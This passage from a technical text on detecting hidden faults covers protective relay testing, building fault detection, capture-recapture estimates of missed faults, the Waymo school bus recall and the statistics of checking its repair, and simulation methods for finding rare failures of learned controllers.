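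Continuous monitoring reduces unavailability much more than additional tests do. Monitoring the inputs and communications lowers it from 2.05 to 1.22 per 10,000 on the busier line and from 5.94 to 2.96 on the quieter one. Without the monitoring, testing the quieter line's relay every three years instead of every 12 lowers it only to about 5.4, because the relay spends four times as long out of service for tests. On the busier line, any extra test increases unavailability.

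Genz and colleagues conclude that one maintenance test during a relay's working life of 20 years or more is enough, "particularly where power system faults are less frequent". That qualification is odd, since tests are more useful in their model on lines with fewer faults. But even on the line with fewer faults, lengthening the test interval from 12 to 20 years raises the unavailability only from 5.94 to about 6.1 per 10,000.

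The model is more sensitive to its assumption about how often relays fail. The 500-year figure leaves out failures that customers never reported and those they reported within six months of shipment. With a figure of 100 years, the model's lowest unavailability for the busier line is almost five times as high.

### Wrong settings and mistakes left behind

Returned hardware is poor evidence about wrong settings or logic. An owner who finds a wrong setting corrects it and keeps the relay instead of returning it to the manufacturer. Records of misoperations are a better source because they include every cause.

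The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, collects these records across the continent. According to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), protective equipment operated 19,370 times in 2024, and 1,085 of those operations (5.6%) were misoperations, the lowest count in five years. Incorrect settings and relay failures were the most common causes. Misoperations contributed to 34 of the 60 transmission disturbances that met NERC's criteria for analysis that year.

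Regional bodies publish counts by cause. The western figures below cover one quarter and come from WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. The eastern figures cover a full year and come from ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*. An as-left error is a mistake someone made while working on the equipment and didn't correct before leaving.

| Cause | Western grid, last quarter of 2025 | ReliabilityFirst region, 2024 |
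|---|---|---|
| Incorrect settings | 17 (32%) | 23 (17%) |
| Relay failures | 11 (21%) | 29 (22%) |
| As-left errors | 10 (19%) | 15 (11%) |
| All causes | 53 | 133 |

Relay failures account for just over a fifth of misoperations in both regions, so even self-tests that detected every relay failure would leave nearly four fifths of misoperations. However, the counts understate what self-tests achieve, because a relay repaired after a self-test alarm may never misoperate.

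Settings and as-left errors together account for 51% of the western misoperations and 29% of the eastern ones. Self-tests rarely help with either kind of error. As Barnes and colleagues note, a technician who fails to restore the original settings after maintenance creates a new hidden failure, and there is some evidence that maintenance has become the main source of hidden failures.

A detected fault can also keep causing failures until someone repairs it. In the northeastern region, misoperations rose from 145 in 2023 to 191 in 2024, and NERC attributes part of the rise to equipment that misoperated again before its owner finished correcting it.

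### Replacing tests with self-diagnostics

Grid rules already let self-tests replace some manual tests. According to Genz and colleagues, NERC's maintenance standard allows up to 12 years between tests of a digital relay that diagnoses itself, raises an alarm when its power supply fails, and samples current and voltage at least three times per AC cycle. Operators of relays outside NERC's rules, such as those in many factories, often follow a guide from the InterNational Electrical Testing Association. For an average digital relay with a medium reliability requirement, the guide recommends a visual inspection every month and electrical and mechanical tests every year.

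In *Development of Low-Maintenance Protection and Control Systems* (2011), the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities, argued for relying on self-tests. A self-test can reveal a failure immediately instead of at the next scheduled test. Fewer scheduled tests also mean fewer mistakes by technicians, who sometimes leave test switches in the wrong position or damage a part without noticing.

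Longer test intervals also save a lot of labour. According to EPRI, a large utility has 10,000 to 50,000 relays. If a utility with 30,000 relays spends four hours testing each one every 12 years, it needs 10,000 hours a year, compared with 120,000 hours if it tests them yearly.

The Markov model leaves out mistakes made during tests, and adding them strengthens the argument about mistakes. The calculation is much like the earlier one for scheduled tests. If each test has probability e of leaving the relay disabled until the next short circuit or test, each mistake on the quieter line disables it for 1.71 years on average. With one test every 12 years, the unavailability rises by e × 1.71/12, or about e/7. With one mistake in 200 tests, the increase is 7.1 per 10,000, which is more than the original model's total of 5.94 per 10,000.

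The benefit of the tests is much smaller. Without scheduled tests, the model's unavailability would rise only from 5.94 to about 6.5 per 10,000. A test every 12 years therefore does more good than harm only if technicians leave a relay disabled in fewer than about one test in 2,700.

That calculation covers only the relay, whereas a test that trips the circuit breaker also checks the wiring and the breaker's mechanism. A relay can continuously check that current could flow through the coil that trips the breaker, but EPRI points out that only an actual trip shows whether the breaker will open. The calculation is therefore a good reason to stop routine tests of the relay's electronics, but not to stop trip tests. It also gives more reason to check the relay after every test.

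Real operations can replace some of the trip tests. When a relay clears a short circuit correctly and its event report shows which parts worked, some utilities restart the test interval for those parts. EPRI calls this natural testing. In 2011, only a few utilities had strong programmes for studying the records of every short circuit. Most looked at them only when something seemed to have gone wrong, so they left much of the evidence from correct operations unused.

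Relying on self-tests also has risks. EPRI describes relays in which the protection program could stop running without setting off the alarm meant to report it. The manufacturers corrected the flaw, and EPRI considers the remaining risk insignificant compared with the risks of manual testing. That is probably right for a single relay, but a flaw in the self-test program is a design fault, so it could be present in thousands of relays at once. Testing a small sample of relays every year would be a cheap way to look for such a flaw.

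Some older relays combine analogue measuring circuits with a digital processor and periodically switch themselves to an internal test signal. EPRI asks whether such a relay could get stuck in test mode, unable to protect the line, without triggering an alarm. The draft NERC standard of the time required periodic tests of these relays, which avoided the question.

Technicians who rarely work on relays also lose practice, so their repairs may take longer and include more mistakes. EPRI recommends keeping a working copy of the protection system in a laboratory, where technicians can practise repairs and engineers can introduce failures to check that the alarms go off.

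### Engineers and software in the same two buildings

The trial by Kelsey and Cohen compared manual review with real-time alarms. Their firm's engineers carried out retro-commissioning at the two Silicon Valley office buildings described earlier, while a commercial program analysed the same control-system data. The engineers then estimated how much each correction would save per year.

| Estimated yearly savings | Found by both | Software alone | Engineers alone |
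|---|---|---|---|
| First building | $30,200 | $5,400 | $61,500 |
| Second building | $19,300 | $12,200 | $139,300 |
| Total | $49,500 | $17,600 | $200,800 |

These totals come from adding up the study's itemised list. Its abstract instead reports $67,000 found by both and $183,000 found by the engineers alone. But $67,000 is roughly the software's entire total, including the $17,600 that only it found, and $183,000 is the engineers' total minus the software's.

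Both methods found the faulty outdoor-air cooling in each building, a fault much like building A's jammed damper. Both also found that the boilers ran too much, but the software's explanation was wrong because it assumed a different way of controlling the water temperature. The software also estimated that the boiler problem cost more than the building's yearly gas bill.

The software missed equipment that ran when nobody needed it, because it had no data on when people used the building. It also missed waste in the lighting and kitchen, which weren't connected to the control system it was reading. The engineers missed the exhaust fans that ran too often and faults in individual airflow boxes, which they would normally check only a sample of.

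More than half of the savings that only the engineers found, $118,100 of the $200,800, came from better ways of adjusting air temperature and pressure to demand. Many of these changes probably improved the design rather than fixed a defect. Without that $118,100, the engineers' total falls from $250,300 to $132,200, about twice the software's.

The trial wasn't independent, and the bias probably favours the engineers, who worked for the same firm as Kelsey and Cohen. When the software missed problems the engineers had already found, they used their findings to troubleshoot it, which presumably increased the overlap. The software also influenced the engineers' work, since one of its warnings led them to redesign the exhaust fan controls. The program was an early version, installed in 2010 and 2011.

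Over the life of the repairs, engineers alone were a slightly better investment than the combination in the first building, but the combination was better in the second. The calculation left out faults the software might find later, although continuous monitoring is the software's main advantage over a one-off review. Like the earlier cost figures for retro-commissioning, these results measure energy savings, so they provide little evidence about rare faults that waste no energy.

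### Estimating how many faults both methods missed

When two methods search the same system, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and counting the tags in a later catch.

Suppose the system has N faults. One method finds n₁ of them, the other finds n₂, and m faults appear on both lists. If the methods are independent, the second finds the same share of the first method's faults as it does of all faults, so m/n₁ = n₂/N. Rearranging gives

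N = n₁n₂/m

For example, suppose a yearly review of a group of buildings finds 30 faults and an alarm program finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24/18 = 40 faults. The two methods found 36 different faults between them, so about 4 remain undetected.

The estimate is too low if the methods miss the same kinds of faults. Suppose the buildings also have 20 faults in their smoke-clearing modes and there has been no fire. Neither the review nor the alarm program has any data on that mode, so all three counts stay the same. The estimate is still 40, but the true number is 60.

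Even partial blind spots can make the formula underestimate the number of faults. Suppose that 30 of 60 faults are obvious and each method finds 80% of them, while the other 30 are subtle and each method finds 10% of them. Each method then finds 27 faults on average, with 19.5 on both lists. The formula gives about 37 faults in all, with fewer than 3 still to be found, but about 25 actually remain, nearly all of them subtle.

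The estimate can also be too high if each method mainly finds faults that the other can't detect, because the overlap is then small. Kelsey and Cohen's list has 11 items, of which the software found 5 and the engineers 9, with 3 in common. The formula gives a total of 15, so 4 items would remain to be found. But the software and the engineers mainly found different problems, which raises the estimate, while the troubleshooting probably lowered it. The overlap is also too small to rely on, since the estimate would be about 11 with 4 items in common and more than 22 with 2.

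The estimate is more useful if an engineer calculates it separately for each operating state. A state with no visits then has no estimate, whereas a single total would hide that gap. An engineer can also introduce known faults and count how many each method finds. If an alarm program finds 6 out of 10, its coverage is roughly 60%. This figure doesn't depend on how similar the methods are, but it is only accurate if the introduced faults are about as hard to find as the real ones.

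Adding a scheduled test is often better than refining the estimate, because a test can cover states that have produced no data. Testing the smoke-clearing mode once in each building could find many of the 20 faults that the formula leaves out.

### Matching the method to the fault

The choice depends on how often the system enters the state in which the fault appears, whether the failure is visible in stored or live data, whether someone can safely create the state, and how long the owner can wait.

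| Fault | How often the state occurs | Visible in data | Safe to create the state | Tolerable delay | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damper jammed at its minimum | Every spring | Yes | Yes | Months | Alarm if the software is already there, otherwise a review in May |
| Exhaust fan following a poor control sequence | Daily | Yes, but it matches the program | Yes | Months | Review of what the sequence is meant to achieve |
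| Smoke-clearing mode that doesn't start | Almost never | No | Yes, outside working hours | None once there is a fire | Scheduled test |
| Dead relay processor | Always | Yes, to a self-test | Not needed | Hours | Self-test with an alarm |
| Loose connection that comes and goes | Unpredictable | Only while it lasts | Only if someone knows the trigger | Depends on the function | Alarm that stores the readings |
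| Relay setting that no longer suits the grid | A few times a decade | Rarely before the failure | Only with simulated signals | None once the state occurs | Review whenever the grid changes |
| Flight computer that mishandles repeated spikes | Three known occasions in 128 million hours | Partly | Only in a simulator | None | Simulated tests of the design, plus review of near-failures |

If no delay in detection is tolerable, the owner has to find the fault before the system enters the state that exposes it. An alarm that detects only the failure comes too late unless it can trigger a safe response by itself. If it can't, the owner has to use a test, a simulation or a design review, even if the alarm would be cheaper.

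For example, a digital relay might protect a line that has one short circuit every two years. A failed processor, memory chip or power supply should set off the self-test alarm, so the owner needs to connect that alarm to a control room where someone will respond. The repair takes about a day if there is a spare relay.

The relay's current and voltage readings are always available. Every 30 seconds, a program can compare them with those from a neighbouring relay and check the communications channel. These checks halve the unavailability in the model and use features the relay already has.

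The output contacts operate only when the relay trips, so before a trip no stored or live data show whether they work. If the relay has recently cleared a short circuit, its event report is enough to check them. Otherwise a technician can pulse the contacts, preferably when the line is already out of service for other work, taking the precautions described earlier against mistakes that remain after the test.

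An engineer should also check the relay's settings against the grid when the relay goes into service and again whenever someone adds a line, a power station or a large customer nearby. After each short circuit in the area, someone should read the event report, even if the relay didn't trip.

Power flow can rise without any new construction, as it did at Niagara in 1965, so a review triggered only by changes to the grid could miss it. An alarm can catch the rise by comparing the flow on the line with the flow at which the relay would trip. At Niagara, an alarm set at 90% of the relay's setting, or about 338 megawatts, would have gone off before the blackout, while the relay was still working as its engineers had intended.

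## Finding faults of learned controllers in fleet records and checking the repair

An alarm at 90% of the relay's setting would have worked at Niagara because somebody had written the setting down. A learned controller is fitted to data, so it has no written setting on which to base such an alarm. For example, a self-driving car might give cyclists plenty of room in every recording its developers have watched, but too little to a cyclist towing a trailer at dusk. No line of the program mentions trailers or dusk, so nobody can discover by reading the code that the car fails in those conditions.

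### What changes when behaviour is learned

An engineer can still list states by describing situations from the outside, such as "cyclist ahead, low light", but the list is a guess about which differences affect the controller's behavior and will probably leave some out.

A learned controller can also fail while every component is working. The cameras deliver clear pictures and the brakes respond, but the car still does the wrong thing, and a self-test finds no fault. The A330's flight computers also had a flaw without any broken component, but once investigators understood it, they could point to the 1.2-second holding period and Airbus could remove it. A learned mapping may consist of millions of fitted numbers, none of which is wrong by itself. Engineers commonly refit the mapping with more examples of the troublesome situation, which can change its behaviour in other situations.

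Reviewers may disagree about whether a failure occurred. Whether a damper opened is a matter of fact, but an eight-second wait before a car joins traffic could be cautious or obstructive. Reviewers therefore need a written criterion for failure before they start counting.

Each software release is in some respects a new system. Suppose the old release has met a certain situation 10,000 times and the new one 200 times, and neither has failed. If the old record still counts in full, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the failure rate. If only the new record counts, the bound is 1.5%. How much of the old record still applies depends on what the developers changed, and a change in one part can alter how another part behaves. For a rare and dangerous situation, the cautious choice is to count only the new release's record.

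### Reviewing a fleet's records

Reviewers of a fleet's records sort them by situation, much as the engineer sorted building A's readings by weather. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is a good guide to what each record should contain. The agency asked Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, about its cars' behaviour around stopped school buses. For each incident, it asked for the exact software version, the time and place, whether a person was supervising on board, and any help the car had requested from a remote operator. It also asked how Waymo first learned of the incident, which helps show which detection methods work.

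Most fleets record far more driving than anyone can watch, so reviewers tend to look at runs that an automatic filter has flagged for events such as hard braking. A confident mistake may not involve hard braking, so reviewers also have to watch a random sample of uneventful runs to find such mistakes.

Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 school buses in a week and the filter flags 10 of the encounters. A reviewer watches those 10 and a random 300 of the other 2,990, which takes about ten hours at two minutes each. If one of the 300 contains a failure, the best estimate is about ten unflagged failures that week. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 50, but the reviewer now knows that the filter misses failures. The reviewer should draw the sample from school bus encounters, because a random sample of all driving would contain hardly any of these encounters.

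This sorting can miss faults because the label "stopped school bus" usually comes from the same software that drives the car, whereas the building engineer could take the outdoor temperature from a thermometer. If the software misclassifies the bus as a parked lorry, the car drives past and the log records a parked lorry, so a search for illegally passed school buses misses the incident. Reports from outsiders don't depend on the car's labels, so they can reveal such failures.

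### The Waymo school bus recall

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers have to stop and stay stopped while the bus displays these signals.

Waymo released a new version of its driving software on 20 August 2025, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car with no human supervisor on board came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. It paused, drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around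 a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo gave a different account of the Atlanta incident. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the company said that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. If so, whether the car failed depends on whether it is judged by what the bus was displaying or by what its sensors could detect.

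The news from Atlanta led the Austin Independent School District in Texas to check its own bus footage. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district's bus drivers had not mentioned any Waymo cars. But all 519 of its buses had cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 illegal passes since the school year began, about 1.5 a week.

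Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) also dates the first known event to 22 September. Waymo found that event through its own monitoring, and the car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on, so it may not be the Atlanta incident. In October, engineers investigating a rise in the rate of such events worked out why the cars were moving off again.

The software had a feature meant to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. The feature was older than the release and, according to Waymo, had not caused this behaviour before. Like the relay setting at Niagara, it became a fault because something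 around it changed. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but they had not yet used the old feature with the new predictions. Waymo does not specify whether the prediction method was learned from data or written by hand, but in either case reviewers could find the fault only by examining what the cars did around buses.

On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a correction before the next regular release. The new software no longer put making way for another vehicle ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. Cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November, Waymo told the Austin district that updates were in place, and the district then recorded five more violations. The district concluded prematurely that the updates weren't working. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of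 the 19 violations to 14 November, before the rollout ended, so the five cars may still have had the old software.

That explanation doesn't fit an incident on 1 December. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that the district cited the incident as evidence that the problem remained. Waymo's recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. The district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test in a parking lot, and two or three more violations followed.

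*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin count had reached 23 by late January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, opened its own investigation that month. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped correctly for a bus loading children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

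The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, as Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the Austin incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, so January 2027 at the earliest.

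On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall had fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026".

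NHTSA has not concluded that the repair failed, and a majority of incidents after the update would not prove that it did. The faulty release was in use for about 13 weeks, and the query opened about 50 weeks after the update. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would have come after the repair, even though the weekly rate would have fallen from about 1.5 to 0.6. NHTSA had also asked Waymo for incidents going back three years, so it may have compared different periods. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the Bot Mutiny blog's reading of the filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential, so the real counts are unavailable.

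### Miles and encounters

Even complete counts would need to be divided by the number of opportunities for the fault to show. Companies usually use miles driven instead. Austin's 19 violations took place over about 12.5 weeks, in which Waymo's whole fleet drove about 25 million miles, based on NHTSA's figure. The resulting rate of one violation per 1.3 million miles is low partly because it includes miles on roads with no school bus to pass.

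Blad reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. He gave no exact number, and some of those buses may have been driving normally. The table shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Only the mileage row is based on published figures. The other rows assume 3,000 encounters a week, one in five with a stopped bus displaying its signals, and a tenth of those in Austin.

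| Denominator | Amount in 12.5 weeks | Rate for 19 violations |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven by the whole fleet | 25 million | 1 per 1.3 million miles |
| Encounters with any school bus, whole fleet | 37,500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Encounters with a stopped bus displaying its signals, whole fleet | 7,500 | 1 in 400 |
| The same, Austin only | 750 | 1 in 40 |

Only the last row uses violations and encounters from the same place. The three rows above it understate the rate because they include driving in cities whose violations are not among the 19. NHTSA evidently saw the need to count encounters, since its letter asked how many times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

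Mileage is especially misleading in the summer, when cars meet almost no stopped school buses. Suppose the fleet drives 20 million miles during a ten-week school holiday and passes no school buses illegally. If the fault still occurred at its old rate per mile, the chance of such a clean record would be about 1 in 4 million. But when measured by encounters with stopped buses, the summer record adds almost no evidence that the repair worked.

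Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers also requires knowing how often each group meets a stopped school bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes the November update made its cars better than people in these situations. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. At 1.5 a week, Waymo would account for about 54 in a 36-week school year, or 0.8%. That would be worse than the average driver if Waymo's cars make up 0.1% of the vehicles that meet Austin's stopped buses, but better if they make up 5%.

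### How many clean encounters a repair needs

Suppose the fault appeared once in every r encounters before a repair. If the repair did nothing, the chance of n clean encounters in a row would be (1 − 1/r)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3r, as in the rule of three. After 3r clean encounters, an engineer can therefore reject the old rate at 95% confidence.

At the table's fault rate of 1 in 400, the fleet needs about 1,200 clean encounters with stopped buses displaying their signals to check the repair. On the table's assumptions, the fleet of 3,000 cars has 600 of these encounters a week in term time, so the check takes two weeks. A single car would have one every five weeks and would need 115 years.

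Passing this check rules out only the old failure rate. A repair that removed half the failures would have a 22% chance of producing 1,200 clean encounters, and one that removed 90% would have a 74% chance. Ruling out a tenth of the old rate requires 30r clean encounters, or 12,000, which takes the fleet 20 weeks.

The factor of 3 also assumes that the engineer knows r, but she usually has to estimate it from a handful of failures. Suppose there were k failures in m encounters before the repair and none in n encounters afterwards. If the rate never changed, each failure was equally likely to fall on any of the m + n encounters, so the chance that all k came before the repair is about

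(m/(m + n))^k

Setting this to 5% and using m/k as the estimate of r gives the number of clean encounters needed:

| Failures seen before the repair | Clean encounters needed afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19r |
| 2 | 6.9r |
| 5 | 4.1r |
| 19 | 3.2r |

After a single failure, the fleet needs more than six times as many clean encounters as the simple rule gives, because one failure is weak evidence about how common the fault was. Searching old records for earlier failures before checking the repair is therefore worthwhile, as Austin did in the Waymo case when it reviewed its footage.

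If a failure occurs during the check, the repair may still have helped. When r is well known, only one failure in 4.7r encounters is also enough to reject the old rate. But the engineer should choose the standard before the check starts. If she plans on 3r clean encounters but extends the check to 4.7r when she sees one failure, a useless repair has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Austin's weekly counts of violations allow a rough check of Waymo's repair. The total rose from 19 to 23 between mid-November and 23 January, a period with about seven school weeks. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been 10 or 11 new violations, and the chance of four or fewer is about 2%. The repair therefore probably helped, but because the counts are not rates per encounter, this assumes that Waymo's cars met as many stopped buses each week as before.

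The four later violations may have had other causes. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the recalled fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. If all 12 were in Austin, either the other seven of the district's 19 violations had different causes or Waymo didn't link them to the fault. Different causes are plausible because Austin's violations began in the first week of classes in August, before most cars had the new release, and Atlanta's schools counted nine from May 2025 onward. Austin's transport director also told School Transportation News that some Waymo cars hadn't stopped at all, whereas the recall describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved on. Seven violations in 12.5 weeks is 0.56 a week, or about four in seven weeks. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with a repair that completely removed the recalled fault and left the other causes in place.

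The same calculation applies to Waymo's statement about citations. Austin had roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. At a rate of four violations in seven weeks, there would have been about 11 in that period, and the chance of none would be well below 1 in 10,000. If the statement is complete and the cars still met as many buses, their behaviour probably improved again after March. However, a citation requires a camera and an official who acts on the footage, and Waymo's first known event led to no citation. Monthly counts from Waymo of illegal passes and encounters with stopped buses would be much better evidence.

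### Faults that move

A repair can also remove a fault in one situation and create one in another. Waymo built the feature to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, and the repair makes them stay stopped more often. A car might now wait correctly for a school bus while blocking an ambulance behind it. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has described such a case, but a reviewer who counts only illegal passes would miss it. The reviewer should also compare how often cars obstruct other vehicles near stopped buses before and after the update.

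On 12 January, the car stopped as it should for a bus that was loading children, but then passed it because of the remote assistant's answer. A reviewer who checks only whether the old fault has gone would record this as a success. The reviewer needs to count failures both by result, to find out whether the buses are safe, and by cause, to find out whether the repair worked.

The assistant's answer is part of the control loop, so encounters that lead to a question should be listed as a separate state. Suppose that 1 encounter in 50 leads to a question and assistants answer 1 question in 100 wrongly. This failure then occurs once in 5,000 encounters, so checking a repair on the road takes 15,000 encounters without the failure. Only 300 of those involve a question, so the company can instead show assistants 300 recorded scenes, mixed in with their normal work so that they don't know which ones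 are tests.

When developers retrain a learned controller, they may not know where its behaviour has changed, so reviewers have to compare the old and new releases in every situation on their list. If they compare 200 situations at 95% confidence, about ten will appear to have changed even if none has. They can check apparent changes by watching recordings or by seeing whether the differences persist in the next few weeks of driving. The comparison can't cover situations that the new release hasn't encountered yet, which is one reason developers also search for failures in simulation.

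## Searching for rare failures of learned controllers in simulation

A simulator lets developers test a new release in situations it hasn't yet encountered on the road, without risking injury. The simulator calculates what the surroundings do and what the sensors would report, and the controller responds as it would in a real car. Developers repeat these tests at each release, and they serve as the learned controller's scheduled tests.

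*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Either of the first two can be enough for a developer looking for something to fix, but deciding whether a release is safe enough requires the third, which usually takes far more simulation runs.

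### What random trials cost

The simplest way to estimate the probability is to draw conditions at random, as often as they occur on the road, and count the failures. If a failure has probability p, then N runs produce about Np failures, and the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by p) is about 1/√(Np). The number of runs needed for a relative error of δ is therefore

N = 1/(pδ²)

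Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ to within 10% by random trials takes 10 million runs, enough to produce about 100 failures. Beck and Zuev (2015) point out in *Rare Event Simulation* that the number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many variables describe the conditions or how irregular the dangerous combinations are. Random trials are therefore a dependable check on more sophisticated methods when there is enough computing time to run them.

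In a recent test of truck software, described below, each random run took about 47 seconds on a computer rented for $1.20 an hour. Ten million runs would take one computer 15 years and cost about $157,000. A thousand computers could finish in under six days, so this is feasible for one situation, but testing 200 situations would cost about $31 million for every release.

Rarer failures take even more computation to find. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) wanted 1,000 genuine failures of a simulated lunar lander to use as a reference. The lander missed its pad about once in 1.8 million runs, so they needed 2 billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

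Random trials also mostly test common situations. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) planted seven faults in a simple simulated car and compared random road maps with maps chosen to fill a grid of 216 situations. Both sets of maps revealed all seven faults. With the chosen maps, the share of runs that revealed a fault was only 3 to 6 percentage points higher for five of the faults, but 16 points higher for the two that appeared only during overtaking. These figures are rough, because about a third of runs ended in an accident even without a planted fault, but they suggest that spreading tests across situations helps most with state-dependent faults.

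### Drawing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road, then corrects for this by weighting each failure. If conditions x have probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the simulation, a failure under x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. The estimated probability of failure is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

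Suppose 1 cyclist in 10,000 is towing a trailer at dusk, and the car hits 1 in 10 of those cyclists and no others. The true probability of a collision is then 10⁻⁵ per cyclist. An engineer who suspects that trailers cause collisions runs 2,000 simulations and puts a trailer at dusk in 1,000 of them. About 100 of those runs end in a collision. Each collision is weighted by the trailer's true frequency divided by its frequency in the simulations, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, or 10⁻⁵. Its relative error is about 10%, the same as for 10 million random simulations.

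The saving depends on the engineer guessing correctly. Suppose the car also hits 1 in 10 horse riders in low sun, and these riders are as rare as the trailers. The true probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁵. The 2,000 runs have only about a 1% chance of including such a collision, so the engineer usually sees none and reports half the true value. If one occurs, it has a weight of about 2, and the estimate is about 50 times the true value. Beck and Zuev warn that an estimate is very poor when the chosen distribution produces no failures or when the weights vary widely.

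### Approaching a failure in steps

Subset simulation doesn't require a guess about which conditions are dangerous. It needs a measure of how close each run came to failing, such as the smallest gap between the car and the cyclist. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, describes the procedure, which for the car would go like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 random encounters and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. If all of those were under 1.5 metres, the probability of a gap that small is about 0.1.
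2. Make small random changes to those 100 encounters to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that takes the gap back above 1.5 metres. The program also rejects some changes towards unlikely conditions, so that rare conditions don't become too common.
3. Keep the 100 smallest gaps from the new set. If these are under 1.1 metres, the probability of a gap under 1.1 metres, given one under 1.5, is again about 0.1.
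4. Continue until at least 100 of the 1,000 encounters are collisions, then multiply the probabilities.

Five levels, each with a probability of 0.1, give an overall probability of 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵. The first level takes 1,000 runs and the other four take 900 each, for a total of 4,600.

Each level estimates a probability of 0.1 from 1,000 runs, which gives a relative error of √(0.9/100), or 9.5%. If the errors at the five levels are independent, the overall relative error is √5 times that, or 21%. Random trials would need about 2.2 million runs to match that. In practice the error exceeds 21%, because runs made by slightly changing earlier ones resemble each other and so provide less information. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a variant that uses importance sampling to generate the runs at each level.

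Zuev tested the method on a simple problem with a known failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰. It estimated the probability at 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 9,100 runs. The same number of random trials would almost certainly have produced no failures.

The method works poorly if a failure comes without near-failures. On Qantas Flight 72, the flight computers ignored the first false spike and acted on a second one 1.2 seconds later. If the search had measured safety by the aircraft's pitch, simulations with a single spike would have scored the same as simulations with none, so the search would not have favored them.

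### Training a program to cause failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. A second program, the adversary, controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator outputs how likely each disturbance was and whether a failure occurred, and the adversary uses this to improve by trial and error. The method works without information about the controller's inner workings, so it suits learned controllers whose parameters nobody can interpret.

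At each time step, the adversary adds the logarithm of its chosen disturbance's probability to its score, so less likely disturbances result in a lower score. If a run ends without a failure, the adversary also receives a large penalty, which is often larger when the system was further from failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the most likely sequence of disturbances gets the highest score.

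The method's first major use was in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how researchers used it on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They found several kinds of near mid-air collision, reported them to the developers, and contributed evidence for the system's certification. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars.

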